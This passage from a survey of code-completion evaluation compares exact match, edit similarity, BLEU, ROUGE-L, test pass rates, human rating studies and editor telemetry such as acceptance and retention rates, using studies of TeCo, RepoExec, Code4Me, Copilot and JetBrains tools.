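| TeCo without reranking | 60.80 | 19.49 | 15.99 | 41.64 | 63.38 | 65.42 |
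| TeCo | 76.22 | 28.63 | 18.96 | 43.15 | 64.12 | 66.09 |

TeCo, the model that the paper introduces, receives extra information about the program, such as the types of its variables. It writes ten candidate statements, compiles and runs them, and moves the runnable ones to the top of the list. This last step, called reranking, raised the share of runnable statements by 9 points, from 19.49% to 28.63%, while EM rose by 3 points and ES and ROUGE-L rose by only 0.7 points each.

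The gain in runnable statements comes partly from TeCo selecting for them. Exact match also rose, although TeCo does not select for it, which indicates that many of the newly chosen statements were better in other ways too.

The scores disagree more sharply on a harder task, writing the first assertion (the statement that checks the result) in a test method. The table includes two older systems built for this task. ATLAS generates the text of an assertion, and TOGA lists possible assertions and picks one.

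| Model | Compiles | Runs | EM | BLEU | ES | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.62 | 1.45 | 0.23 | 21.81 | 54.19 | 50.87 |
| TOGA | 25.61 | 9.37 | 9.10 | 26.51 | 31.00 | 29.38 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 44.45 | 16.87 | 8.79 | 40.26 | 67.08 | 67.42 |
| TeCo | 67.93 | 30.29 | 17.37 | 44.27 | 68.43 | 69.35 |

ATLAS leads TOGA by more than 20 points on both ES and ROUGE-L, but its assertions almost never compile. EM and BLEU correctly rank TOGA higher. However, EM also ranks TOGA slightly above CodeT5, even though CodeT5's assertions run nearly twice as often. Almost every runnable assertion from TOGA is an exact match, compared with about half of CodeT5's, so EM misses much more of CodeT5's runnable output.

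The test results and the hand-checked snippets give the share of working code that exact match accepts.

| Code | How the researchers checked it | Working outputs that match the reference exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Java test statements, CodeT5 | ran without error | 82% |
| Assembly snippets | read by hand | 79% |
| Java test statements, TeCo | ran without error | 66% |
| Python snippets | read by hand | 43% |
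| HumanEval functions, GPT-4 | passed tests | 8% |
| MBPP functions, GPT-4 | passed tests | 0.5% |

Exact match rejects most working functions but a much smaller share of working short code. The TeCo and CodeT5 rows differ on the same task, so the share rejected depends on the model as well as on code length. As models get better at writing code that runs, exact match may reject more of it.

The Java figures are uncertain because running without an error is a weak standard. For example, a statement that creates an unused variable will run. Nie and colleagues say their measure overestimates correctness, so some of the runnable statements that exact match rejected were probably wrong. They also replaced all quoted text with a placeholder before training and scoring, which makes exact matches easier.

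A successful build is even weaker evidence that a completion is correct. Jin and Hamdaqa (2025), in *CCCI*, used 289 Java snippets to test completions that copy data from one kind of object to another in a company's warehouse system. They reported CodeBLEU and the share of completions that built. With their method, which gives the model details of the objects and the database, 49.1% built and CodeBLEU was 41.0%. With the original prompt, none of GPT-4o's completions built. Jin and Hamdaqa report that CodeBLEU improved by up to 142.6%, which implies a starting score of about 17%, so GPT-4o received partial credit for code that never built. A successful build doesn't establish that the code copied each value into the right field.

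### How much a passed test proves

A wrong completion can pass if the tests don't cover the case where it fails. Language models wrote RepoExec's tests. When Hai and colleagues added more, the share of lines the tests ran rose from 92.46% to 96.25% and pass@1 fell by more than 5%, so some solutions that had counted as correct were wrong.

Wu, Peng and colleagues, in *RepoMasterEval*, found that line coverage can hide this problem, because a test can run a line without checking its result. Their benchmark removes a snippet from a real Python or TypeScript file, often from the middle of a function, and runs the project's tests on the model's replacement. To check the tests, they used *mutation testing*, which makes small deliberate changes to the correct code, such as changing `+=` to `-=` in the shopping-cart line, and counts how many of the altered versions the tests catch. Where the tests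 caught too few, they wrote more tests by hand. The models' pass rates then fell, although line coverage barely changed.

Tests can also reject good code. In RepoExec, if a generated test expected a different result from the developer's function, the researchers changed the test to match the function. A solution that follows the written description but handles an unusual input differently from the developer's function then fails. In such cases the test still compares the solution with the reference, but by behaviour instead of text.

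Many short completions can't have a test result. RepoMasterEval can remove only code that existing tests run. Nie and colleagues had to leave out 17% of their evaluation statements because the developer's own statement didn't run in their setup, for example when a file or another program was missing. The completions that researchers can test therefore come from projects that have good tests and are easy to install, and these may not represent the code developers usually write.

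In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues used these difficulties to argue against pass rates for completion in large projects. They say that building the projects would limit the size of a study and make it harder for others to repeat. They add that similarity to the developer's code also reflects whether a completion follows the project's conventions.

Tested benchmarks are hard to build from real projects. Hai and colleagues report that DevEval, another benchmark of this kind, left out over 99% of functions for lack of suitable tests. But a smaller tested benchmark is still possible. *VITAL-RAG* (2026), which presents a way of choosing project code to show a model, ran all 355 RepoExec tasks with three models. With an earlier method of choosing the code, GPT-5.4 solved 185 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 189 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 53. The paper explains that passing is a stricter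 requirement than similarity because one wrong call to a helper function, or one missing check on the input, can make an otherwise similar function fail.

RepoExec supports the argument about conventions. Hai and colleagues found that models sometimes pass the tests by rewriting a helper function that the project already has, which leaves the developer with duplicate code to maintain. They therefore measured what share of the project's functions, classes and variables used in the reference also appeared in the model's solution. GPT-4o-mini scored 74.75% on this measure and CodeLlama-13B-Python 62.26%, but CodeLlama passed the tests more often (38.65% to 30.29%). Pass rate alone therefore favours the model that reuses less of the project. However, this measure counts only the names that matter for reuse, whereas ES gives as much credit for matching a bracket as for matching a letter in a helper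 function's name.

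## Overlap scores compared with human ratings

Code that needs one small repair fails a test just as useless code does. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) illustrates this with the task "Get rid of None values in dictionary d". One answer, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has an extra closing bracket and would also drop zeros, but a developer could fix it in seconds. Another, `list(d.values())`, loses the dictionary's keys and keeps every `None`. Both fail, but most programmers would rather start from the first.

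In rating studies, researchers ask programmers to grade generated code on a scale, then check whether code with higher grades also gets higher overlap scores. They can compare single snippets, or average the grades and scores for each model and compare models.

### One-line answers and card-game classes

Evtikhiev and colleagues used two Python datasets. CoNaLa contains questions from Stack Overflow, and most of the answers are one line long, about the length of a completion. Five models answered its 472 distinct test questions. In each of Hearthstone's 66 test cases, the model writes a class that describes a card from a trading-card game, and nearly all the classes have the same outline. Only two models were publicly available for Hearthstone.

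Sixteen people graded the CoNaLa answers, with an average of 4.5 grades per snippet, and four people graded every Hearthstone snippet. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). A 3 meant the snippet needed a slight change, a 2 meant it needed significant changes, and a 1 meant writing the solution from scratch would be easier. The grades therefore reflect the work left to the developer, which edit similarity is also meant to estimate. The researchers mixed in the reference answers without labelling them, so the graders didn't know who or what had written a snippet.

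The study compared the grades with six scores: BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CodeBLEU, RUBY (compares program structure where it can) and ChrF (an F-score for runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces). It left out exact match as too strict and did not test edit similarity. The table shows the CoNaLa results for the grades and four of the scores, all on a 100-point scale. TranX is a model that generates code by following the programming language's grammar.

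| Model | Human grade | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 17.5 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 28.3 |
| TranX, pretrained | 35.2 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 46.6 | 31.1 |
| TranX, pretrained and reranked | 40.1 | 33.1 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 32.7 |
| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 56.5 | 50.7 | 42.8 |

The graders scored Codex 20 points above the next model, but the two models' BLEU scores were level. ROUGE-L, METEOR and ChrF rank all five models in the same order as the graders, but only ChrF shows a large lead for Codex. The baseline has a ROUGE-L of 36.5 and a grade of 8.7, so much of its partial credit went to code that people found nearly worthless. For example, when asked to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`, the baseline wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which has a BLEU of 48.

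### How large a difference has to be

Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how large a gap in scores must be before people notice it. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore built artificial models, which gave them 3,321 pairs on CoNaLa. To make each one, they took a model's answers and replaced between 1% and 30% of them, swapping either the worst-graded answers for better ones from other models or the best-graded for worse ones.

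For each pair of models, they resampled the test questions 1,000 times to check whether the difference in scores was statistically significant, and did the same for the grades. They counted a disagreement when only one difference was significant, or when both were but favoured different models. The table gives the percentage of pairs with a disagreement. The columns for a particular gap include only pairs whose scores differed significantly.

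| Score | CoNaLa, all pairs | CoNaLa, gap of 2 to 5 | CoNaLa, gap of 5 to 10 | Hearthstone, all pairs | Hearthstone, gap of 2 to 4 | Hearthstone, gap of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 18.0 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 27.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 20.9 | 0 | no pairs |
| METEOR | 14.2 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 42.1 | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| ChrF | 8.5 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 28.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 62.5 | 0 | no pairs |
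| RUBY | 19.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | no pairs |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that one model must lead by at least five points on CoNaLa, or two on Hearthstone, to be called better with 95% certainty. Their figures support these thresholds for ROUGE-L and ChrF but not for BLEU or METEOR. On CoNaLa, the BLEU ranking still differs from the graders' on 12% of pairs when the gap is five to ten points, and the rate falls below 1% only when the gap exceeds ten points. On Hearthstone, it differs on more than a quarter of pairs even at the largest gaps.

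The Hearthstone result probably comes from the two original models. One leads the other by 5.3 points on BLEU and 4.5 on METEOR, but the graders found no significant difference between them. Each artificial model keeps most of the answers of the model it came from, so it also keeps that model's lead or deficit.

Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal quality. Graders could distinguish 65% to 86% of the CoNaLa pairs that a score couldn't, depending on the score. The artificial models inflate these percentages because the researchers picked the replacements by grade, which built in differences that graders were bound to notice.

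### Why ROUGE-L and ChrF came out ahead

ROUGE-L and ChrF had the lowest overall disagreement on both datasets. Evtikhiev and colleagues don't explain why, but the formulas may partly explain the result on CoNaLa. Neither score needs a run of four matching tokens, which a one-line answer often lacks. The study also pooled BLEU counts over all questions, which gave long answers more weight, but averaged ROUGE-L over individual answers.

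The software may have helped as well. The researchers calculated ROUGE-L with Google's package. If they kept its default tokenizer, ROUGE-L mostly compared names and values. This would suit judging completions from weak models, which often call the wrong function.

Evtikhiev and colleagues did not compare scores with grades for single snippets, because earlier research on translation had found that this takes at least 15 grades per item. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using the same CoNaLa grades. Kendall's tau was 0.148 for BLEU, 0.168 for METEOR, 0.488 for ROUGE-L and 0.507 for ChrF. The small number of grades per snippet makes all these figures less certain, but it doesn't explain why ROUGE-L's tau is more than three times BLEU's.

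METEOR's low figure is odd because ROUGE-1, which also matches single tokens and ignores their order, reached 0.505. METEOR's extra weight on recall and its penalty for scattered matches seem too small to explain the gap, so the scoring programs probably split the code into different tokens.

### Useful code that fails its tests

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) compared how well overlap scores and test results predict how useful programmers find a piece of code. They gave 49 professional programmers at a large technology company 12 HumanEval problems each. For each problem, a participant saw the description, the tests, the reference solution and one model's answer, with the two solutions in random order.

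Participants first judged whether the two solutions were equivalent. They then learned which one came from a model and rated, on five-point scales, how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct. After excluding three participants for fast and inaccurate work, the researchers had ratings for 290 model answers, with about two ratings per answer.

One of these answers, a function for counting even and odd numbers, failed its tests but had an edit similarity of 0.93 to the reference. Programmers rated it 0.9 out of 1 because adding a short absolute-value check would fix it. Edit similarity was much closer to their rating than the test result was.

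Over all 290 answers, however, passing the tests was the better predictor. Its correlation with rated usefulness was 0.62, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. A combination did better than any of them, at 0.70:

combined score = min(1, pass + ES)

Here "pass" is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so code that passes scores 1 and code that fails gets its edit similarity.

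Combining pass/fail results with edit similarity works because they are informative about different answers. Participants rated 75 of the 77 passing answers as at least "somewhat useful", compared with 90 of the 213 failing answers (42%). Failing answers with below-median edit similarity mostly got low ratings, while those with high edit similarity got ratings across the scale. Low edit similarity is therefore good evidence that failing code is useless, but high similarity doesn't reliably indicate that it is useful.

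The 42% is probably too high for ordinary model output. Dibia and colleagues chose their problems so that edit similarity and the tests disagreed on two thirds of them for the largest model, compared with about 30% in the full set. This oversampled failing code that looked nearly right, and probably also lowered the correlations for edit similarity and for the tests.

Ratings of usefulness and effort had a correlation of 0.94, which may be partly because the same person answered both questions within a minute. Edit similarity's correlation with effort was also 0.48, lower than the 0.62 for passing the tests, even though edit similarity counts edits. This is probably because it counts the edits needed to match the reference, while a developer only needs working code. The equivalent rewrite of the shopping-cart line, for example, needs no correction.

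### Near-perfect correlations from three or four systems

*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the CodeBLEU score and compared it with human ratings on three tasks: writing a Java method from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing a bug in a Java method. Ten programmers rated each system's output for 50 cases on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then correlated the systems' average ratings with their average metric scores.

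| Task | Systems | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a method | 4 | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translating | 4 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Fixing a bug | 3 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

These correlations look far stronger than any in the previous studies, but each rests on three or four points. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed values have a correlation above 0.9 about 5% of the time, and with three values this rises to about 14%. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.977 from four points runs from about 0.26 to almost 1, so the data can't show that CodeBLEU's 0.977 is better than BLEU's 0.967.

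A high correlation over a few systems can also hide a serious error. For the five CoNaLa models in the earlier table, the correlation between BLEU and the human grades is 0.85, even though the model that people preferred by 20 points has no lead in BLEU.

One of the published correlations also appears to be wrong. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.923 for BLEU on bug fixing, but the average scores they print give 0.982. With the recalculated figure, BLEU is slightly ahead of CodeBLEU on the task where CodeBLEU's reported advantage was largest.

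Exact match correlated best with the human ratings on bug fixing. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one correct fix, and the judges rated the output by whether it contained that fix. BLEU ranged only from 90.35 to 92.80 because every system copied most of the original method, while exact match rose from 3.00% to 17.60%. Completing the end of a line is similar when the surrounding code allows only one sensible answer. A whole method can be written in more ways, and on that task exact match had the lowest correlation of the three scores, though the difference is again too small to trust.

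One of the four "systems" in the translation task was a group of human programmers. Their translations matched the reference exactly in only 63.5% of cases but got the highest rating, 4.25 out of 5. An exact match rate in the sixties is therefore about the best that skilled programmers achieve on that task.

### Ratings of short completions

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the overlap scores with human ratings of ordinary completed lines of source code. The closest is *FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026), in which models predict the next step in a GitHub Actions workflow. A workflow is a file that lists the commands GitHub runs automatically when, for example, a developer proposes a change to a project.

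The researchers sampled 350 predicted scripts from five models, choosing only scripts that had failed exact match. Two of them graded each script against the developer's version as functionally correct (2), almost correct (1) or incorrect (0). Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case the model wrote `pip install mythx-cli` where the developer had written `pip3 install mythx-cli`. The two commands do the same thing on many computers, and their edit similarity is 0.955.

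Exact match gave every script in the study a 0, but partial credit still correlated with the grades. The rank correlation was 0.692 for ROUGE-L and 0.514 for BLEU-4, so ROUGE-L again did better than BLEU on short code. But shell commands consist mostly of program names, options and paths, and have fewer operators that reverse the meaning of a line. Near misses of the `-=` kind may therefore be rarer than in source code, which would make both scores look more reliable than they are for source code.

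Huang and colleagues also asked five language models to grade the scripts. They recommend using language models as judges because the models can assess what a script does. The judges' correlations with the human grades ranged from 0.382 to 0.703, so the best judge was barely ahead of ROUGE-L, which takes little compute.

### What developers say they want measured

In *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked developers how completion tools should be judged. They interviewed 15 people and then surveyed 599 from 18 companies. For completions of a whole statement or more, 86% wanted tools judged on grammatical correctness, and over 80% chose readability and similarity of function or structure. Fewer supported edit similarity (70%) or n-gram overlap, which includes BLEU (65%). For single tokens, accuracy was the most popular measure, at 79%.

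The researchers also reviewed ten papers on completing statements. Most used n-gram overlap or edit similarity, and none measured grammar or readability. The researchers describe the two overlap measures as not preferred by most participants, but this overstates the result, since about two thirds supported each one.

Grammatical correctness would also be a poor replacement. The line `total -= item.price` is grammatical and readable, so it would get full marks on the two most popular measures even when it is the wrong completion. The survey did not list exact match among the measures for whole statements, so we can't tell from it whether developers would have preferred exact match.

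Other answers come closer to what edit similarity measures. 35% of participants would accept changing no more than a fifth of a completion, and 39% no more than two fifths. Given a choice, 46% preferred less code with fewer mistakes and 40% preferred more code with more to correct. However, only about a third used tools that complete whole statements, and about 13% had tried GitHub Copilot, so many were answering from little experience.

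### Judging code that nobody needed

The graders in these studies judged programs they were not writing, had time to read each snippet, and faced no consequences for giving a low grade. A developer working in an editor glances at a suggestion while thinking about something else, and may miss a mistake that a grader would catch.

Seeing the reference makes mistakes even easier to catch. Dibia's participants and Huang's graders could both see it, and a wrong operator stands out next to the right one. These raters may have marked down near misses more than developers at work would. They may also have favoured code that resembles the reference, which would make every overlap score look more useful. The CoNaLa graders avoided this problem because they did not know which snippet was the reference.

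Most of the rated code was also longer or more self-contained than a typical completion. Dibia and colleagues first tried functions from real projects, but in pilot tests even expert raters lacked the context to judge them. Ratings are therefore hardest to collect for code that depends on the rest of a project, which is most of what completion tools produce.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's developers use human ratings in a way that avoids some of these problems. Their test set is built from recorded editing sessions, and for each case people have labelled one or more possible suggestions as bad (0), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). A model's suggestion gets the score of the labelled suggestion it matches, and a language model grades any suggestion that matches none. Several answers can therefore count as correct, and an acceptable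 suggestion gets only a tenth of the credit of a good one, far less than edit similarity would usually give it.

The same test set includes cases that check whether the model avoids making an undesirable suggestion. The developers included these cases because a correct edit can still be unwanted at that moment, so the best response is sometimes to suggest nothing. A grader given a finished snippet can judge whether the code is correct, but only the programmer knows whether the suggestion was wanted.

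## What developers accept and keep in their editors

A completion tool can record whether the developer accepts a suggestion and what the line looks like afterwards. These records, called telemetry, come from people writing code they need, so they avoid the main weakness of rating studies, but they are also affected by factors unrelated to the suggestion's text.

### The same models live and offline

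Code4Me, the editor extension that Izadi and colleagues released in 2022, sent each request to the models InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT. It dropped duplicate completions, shuffled the rest and put them in the editor's usual pop-up list, next to suggestions from any other tool the developer had installed. The researchers discarded requests where the model returned nothing or the developer wrote nothing afterwards. This left more than 600,000 completions in twelve languages.

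Average ROUGE-L was mostly between 20 and 40 for all completions and between 50 and 80 for accepted ones. Developers accepted 4.91% of completions on average. Java and Python had similar ROUGE-L scores, but developers accepted more completions in Java. Izadi and colleagues suggest that it is often quicker to type a Python line than to wait for a completion, while Java is wordier, so a completion saves more work. ROUGE-L doesn't measure the work saved because it divides by length.

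The researchers then tested the same models offline, on finished files from projects that the models had not seen in training. InCoder's ROUGE-L did not exceed 40 in any language in live use, but it exceeded 60 in its best language offline. The other two models exceeded 30 in only two languages in live use, but in every language offline.

Part of the gap between live and offline results comes from where developers requested completions. Izadi and colleagues examined 1,690 live requests by hand and found that only 48% were for the rest of a line with nothing to the right of the cursor. In most of the others, the model had to stop before text that was already there. In about 21% of all requests, a correct result required changing that text, which none of the three models could do. Both offline tests hid the rest of the line, so they contained none of these harder cases. Developers also triggered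 completions in the middle of a word, which accounts for 1,173 of the researchers' failure labels.

The offline tests ranked the three models correctly, with InCoder first, UniXcoder second and CodeGPT third. They were less reliable for measuring performance after particular tokens. The models did very well after `>` offline but not in live use, and InCoder's clear lead after `return` in live use almost disappeared offline.

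### Exact matches that developers did not accept

For the same 1,690 requests, the researchers labelled why each model's prediction failed, with at most two labels per prediction. Three of the labels cover cases where the developer overrode a usable suggestion.

| Label | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Matched the final line exactly, but not accepted | 605 |
| Valid, but the developer wrote it differently | 112 |
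| Accepted, then changed | 54 |

The 605 exact matches are 12% of the 5,070 predictions in the sample. They come from fewer than 605 decisions, because a developer who ignored a line that all three models had written produced three labels. Exact match gives each of them full credit, even though the developer typed the code anyway or got it from somewhere else.

Exact match makes the opposite error on the 112 valid alternatives, giving no credit to good suggestions. Exact matches outnumber them by more than five to one, so exact match overstated usefulness in this sample more often than it understated it. Live data undercount these alternatives, however, because one that a developer accepts and keeps becomes the reference and counts as an exact match. An offline test would have marked the same line wrong.

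Two bachelor's theses from the first weeks of Code4Me, when each user got suggestions from one model, report enough data to count how many accepted and unaccepted suggestions were exact matches. For InCoder, Otten found an exact match rate of 62.14% for accepted suggestions and 14.34% for the others, with edit similarity of 83.03 and 47.00. *A User Evaluation of UniXcoder Using Statement Completion in a Real-World Setting* (de Weerdt, 2022) found nearly the same split for UniXcoder, with exact match rates of 62.50% and 16.57% and edit similarity of 84.88 and 44.62. The table below converts the percentages to counts.

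| Python suggestions | InCoder | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, exact match | 412 | 125 |
| Accepted, no exact match | 251 | 75 |
| Not accepted, exact match | 502 | 224 |
| Not accepted, no exact match | 2,999 | 1,128 |

Developers accepted fewer than half of the exact matches, but they accepted them much more often than other suggestions (45% against 8% for InCoder, and 36% against 6% for UniXcoder).

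Otten attributes this to some completions being so short that typing them is easier than selecting them. This is consistent with the scores by length, where suggestions of one to three tokens had the highest exact match rates. A benchmark with many short references can therefore have a high exact match rate even if most of the matching completions save almost no work.

Acceptance also depends on speed. Otten measured a delay of about 80 milliseconds before release, but the average in use was 230 milliseconds because other projects shared the server. A suggestion that appeared after the developer had typed past it was recorded as not selected. Competing tools can also lower recorded acceptance. If a developer takes the right line from another tool, Code4Me's identical line counts as an exact match that nobody accepted.

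### Accepted suggestions that did not match the final line

In both theses, about 38% of accepted suggestions differed from the line 30 seconds later. These suggestions had an average edit similarity of 0.55 for InCoder and 0.60 for UniXcoder, compared with 0.38 and 0.34 for unaccepted suggestions that didn't match. So among completions that exact match scores as 0, the ones developers accepted had higher edit similarity on average.

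A suggestion can fail exact match without containing a mistake. If a developer accepts `total += item` and then types `.price`, they have kept every character of the suggestion, but exact match is 0 and edit similarity is 0.684. De Weerdt also reports that the extension sometimes inserted closing brackets wrongly, which would turn a correct suggestion into a mismatch.

When a developer accepts a suggestion, it can also become the reference, mistakes included. In Otten's data, this can account for at most the 412 accepted matches, without which the overall exact match rate would fall from 21.95% to 12%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many of those developers would have typed the same line themselves. This effect can't explain the gap between live and offline scores, since it raises the live ones.

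In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) checked accepted Copilot suggestions at four intervals, starting 30 seconds after acceptance. They called a suggestion "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the remaining code was less than 33%, or an edit similarity above about 0.67. The table gives the averages over roughly 2,000 users.

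| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

The 64% is close to the 62% in the two theses, although Copilot ran a much larger model and often suggested several lines. Between 30 seconds and ten minutes, the share of unchanged suggestions falls by 18 points and the share of mostly unchanged ones by 10. An exact match rate for accepted code therefore depends heavily on when the researcher checks it. No interval is clearly right, because a developer may later change a line for reasons unrelated to the suggestion.

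### What companies count

Companies with many users can measure behaviour directly, so they don't need a reference completion. GitHub and the code editor maker JetBrains both report the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports accepted and retained characters, which gives long suggestions more weight and excludes code the developer soon deletes. For a new Copilot model, it reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The new model also produced tokens three times as fast, so better text may not be the only reason for the improvement.

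de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, define JetBrains' main measure, the *ratio of completed code*, as the number of symbols that completion inserted divided by all symbols written. If a developer writes 1,000 characters and 300 of them come from accepted suggestions, the ratio is 30%. JetBrains also tracks the *cancel rate*, the share of displayed suggestions that developers dismiss by pressing escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. Typing past a suggestion doesn't count as cancelling.

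These measures can move in opposite directions. De Moor and colleagues added a small model that hides suggestions the developer seems unlikely to accept, and compared users with and without it.

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Ratio of completed code | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |
| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% |

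The drops in completed code were not statistically significant, since each group had between 62 and 151 users, but they appeared in all three languages and in offline tests. A filter can raise the acceptance rate while reducing the amount of completed code. If developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions and a filter hides 30, including three they would have accepted, acceptance rises from 30% to 39% (27 of 70), but developers get three fewer completions. The filter doesn't change the model that writes the code, so the model's exact match and edit similarity on a benchmark would stay the same.

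Ziegler and colleagues tested which measures best reflect how productive developers feel. They matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with their usage records and correlated the average answer to twelve survey questions with each measure. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation, at 0.24. The correlation was 0.23 for the share of displayed suggestions that developers accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds, and 0.21 for the share left entirely unchanged. After ten minutes, these correlations were 0.22 and 0.17.

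At every interval, the measure that allowed small edits correlated at least as strongly as the one that required identical text. This supports partial credit only weakly, because all the correlations are low. The highest explains about 6% of the variation between users. Ziegler and colleagues take the result as a sign that a rough template can be more useful than a correct but obvious line.

They also warn against maximising acceptance, because splitting each suggestion in half and offering the parts in turn would probably double the number of acceptances without helping the developer. Habit also affects the acceptance rate. US users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours on weekdays, and people accepted fewer when they worked at times that were unusual for them. Developers can also misjudge their own productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment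 in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken about 20% longer.

### Whether offline scores predict acceptance

A direct test would score several versions of a model offline with exact match and edit similarity, then give each version to users. Wu and colleagues did this with pass rates instead of text scores. Over one month, a company compared four versions of its own model on their benchmark, RepoMasterEval, and in live use. Relative to the first version, the last one had a pass rate 8.1% higher on TypeScript and 5.1% higher on Python, and an acceptance rate 3.9% higher on TypeScript and 1.2% higher on Python. Its pass rate on HumanEval, which consists of short standalone problems, was 14.8% lower.

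In both languages, the RepoMasterEval pass rate and acceptance changed in the same direction for all three later versions. Three comparisons per language are too few to show how strong the relationship is, but the HumanEval result suggests that the choice of test cases matters. A text score on realistic completions might well predict acceptance better than a pass rate on unrealistic ones.

In *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared exact match and other scores with developers' acceptance of suggestions in live use. They analysed 10,769 completions from the internal coding assistant of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, between 3 March and 24 April 2025. They took the line as it stood when the developer pressed Enter as the reference. For each day with at least 100 completions, they calculated the average of each score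 and the share of suggestions that developers accepted with the Tab key, then correlated the two.

| Score | Correlation with daily acceptance |
|---|---|
| Longest common prefix (LCP) | 0.749 |
| LCP divided by reference length (ROUGE-LCP) | 0.687 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.668 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.650 |
| Exact match | 0.646 |

ROUGE-L and exact match are nearly equal, so ROUGE-L's partial credit added nothing here. The researchers proposed the first two scores themselves. They conclude that prefix scores reflect developers' behaviour best, but the differences are small for so few days. Even if all 53 days counted, the 95% interval for exact match would run from about 0.46 to 0.78, which includes the LCP figure. A paired test could compare the scores better because they all come from the same completions.

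A bigger problem is that the reference is the line as it stands when the developer presses Enter, so a suggestion accepted and left unchanged is an exact match by definition. If developers are in a hurry one day and accept more suggestions without checking them, exact match and the other four scores rise even though the model is no better. Some of the correlation in the table must come from this, so the study can't establish that a higher exact match rate on a benchmark would lead to more acceptance.

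### Scoring the start of a completion

Liu and colleagues base their scores on the idea that developers read a suggestion from left to right, so a mistake near the start should put them off more than one near the end. The *longest common prefix* is the number of characters that match before the first difference, and ROUGE-LCP divides it by the length of the reference. The scores for the shopping-cart line are as follows.

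| Candidate | LCP | ROUGE-LCP | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 19 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cut short, `total += item` | 13 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Wrong operator, `total -= item.price` | 6 | 0.316 | 0.947 |
| Equivalent rewrite, `total = total + item.price` | 6 | 0.316 | 0.654 |
| Unspaced copy, `total+=item.price` | 5 | 0.263 | 0.895 |

ROUGE-LCP improves on edit similarity by not giving the wrong operator a near-perfect score. But it gives the equivalent rewrite the same score as the wrong operator, and it ranks the unspaced copy last, even though that copy runs exactly like the reference. The wrong operator also scores low only because of where the error falls in the line. If the reference is `return a + b` and the model writes `return a + c`, ROUGE-LCP is 0.917, although that completion is wrong too.

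The basic ROUGE-LCP formula gives a score of 1 to any completion that contains the whole reference and then continues, regardless of length. Liu and colleagues put these overlong completions in a separate group when they studied the distribution of scores. Developers accepted some of them, but acceptance was highest for exact matches.

Acceptance generally rose with the length of the matching prefix, except for a small peak at a single character, which the researchers attribute to punctuation such as commas and semicolons. The left-to-right assumption is plausible for a developer typing at the end of a line. It is less obvious for the half of Code4Me requests that had text to the right of the cursor, because the end of the suggestion has to fit that text too.

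The new score and exact match can also rank models differently. When Liu and colleagues changed how they split their C++ training code, exact match rose slightly, from 16.54% to 16.72%, but the average prefix fell from 5.2 to 4.8 characters and BLEU fell from 29.33 to 27.83. The comparison includes no acceptance rates, so it doesn't show which score better reflects what developers accept.

### Edit similarity as the developer's cost

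*From Guessing to Placeholding* draws on 3 million interactions with a completion tool at Tencent. In 61% of them, the developer either edited an accepted suggestion or rejected one that was more than 80% similar to the code they then wrote. The researchers attribute this to wrong guesses at particular tokens. That is probably true of many cases, but the 61% may also include rejected suggestions that matched the developer's code exactly and so had nothing to correct. In Otten's data, such rejections made up 12% of all suggestions.

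Their remedy is to let the model leave a blank, or *placeholder*, where its prediction is uncertain. For example, if the model assigns high probability to `total += item.` but not to any single field after it, it outputs `total += item.` followed by a placeholder. The developer then presses Tab to jump to the placeholder and fills in the field.

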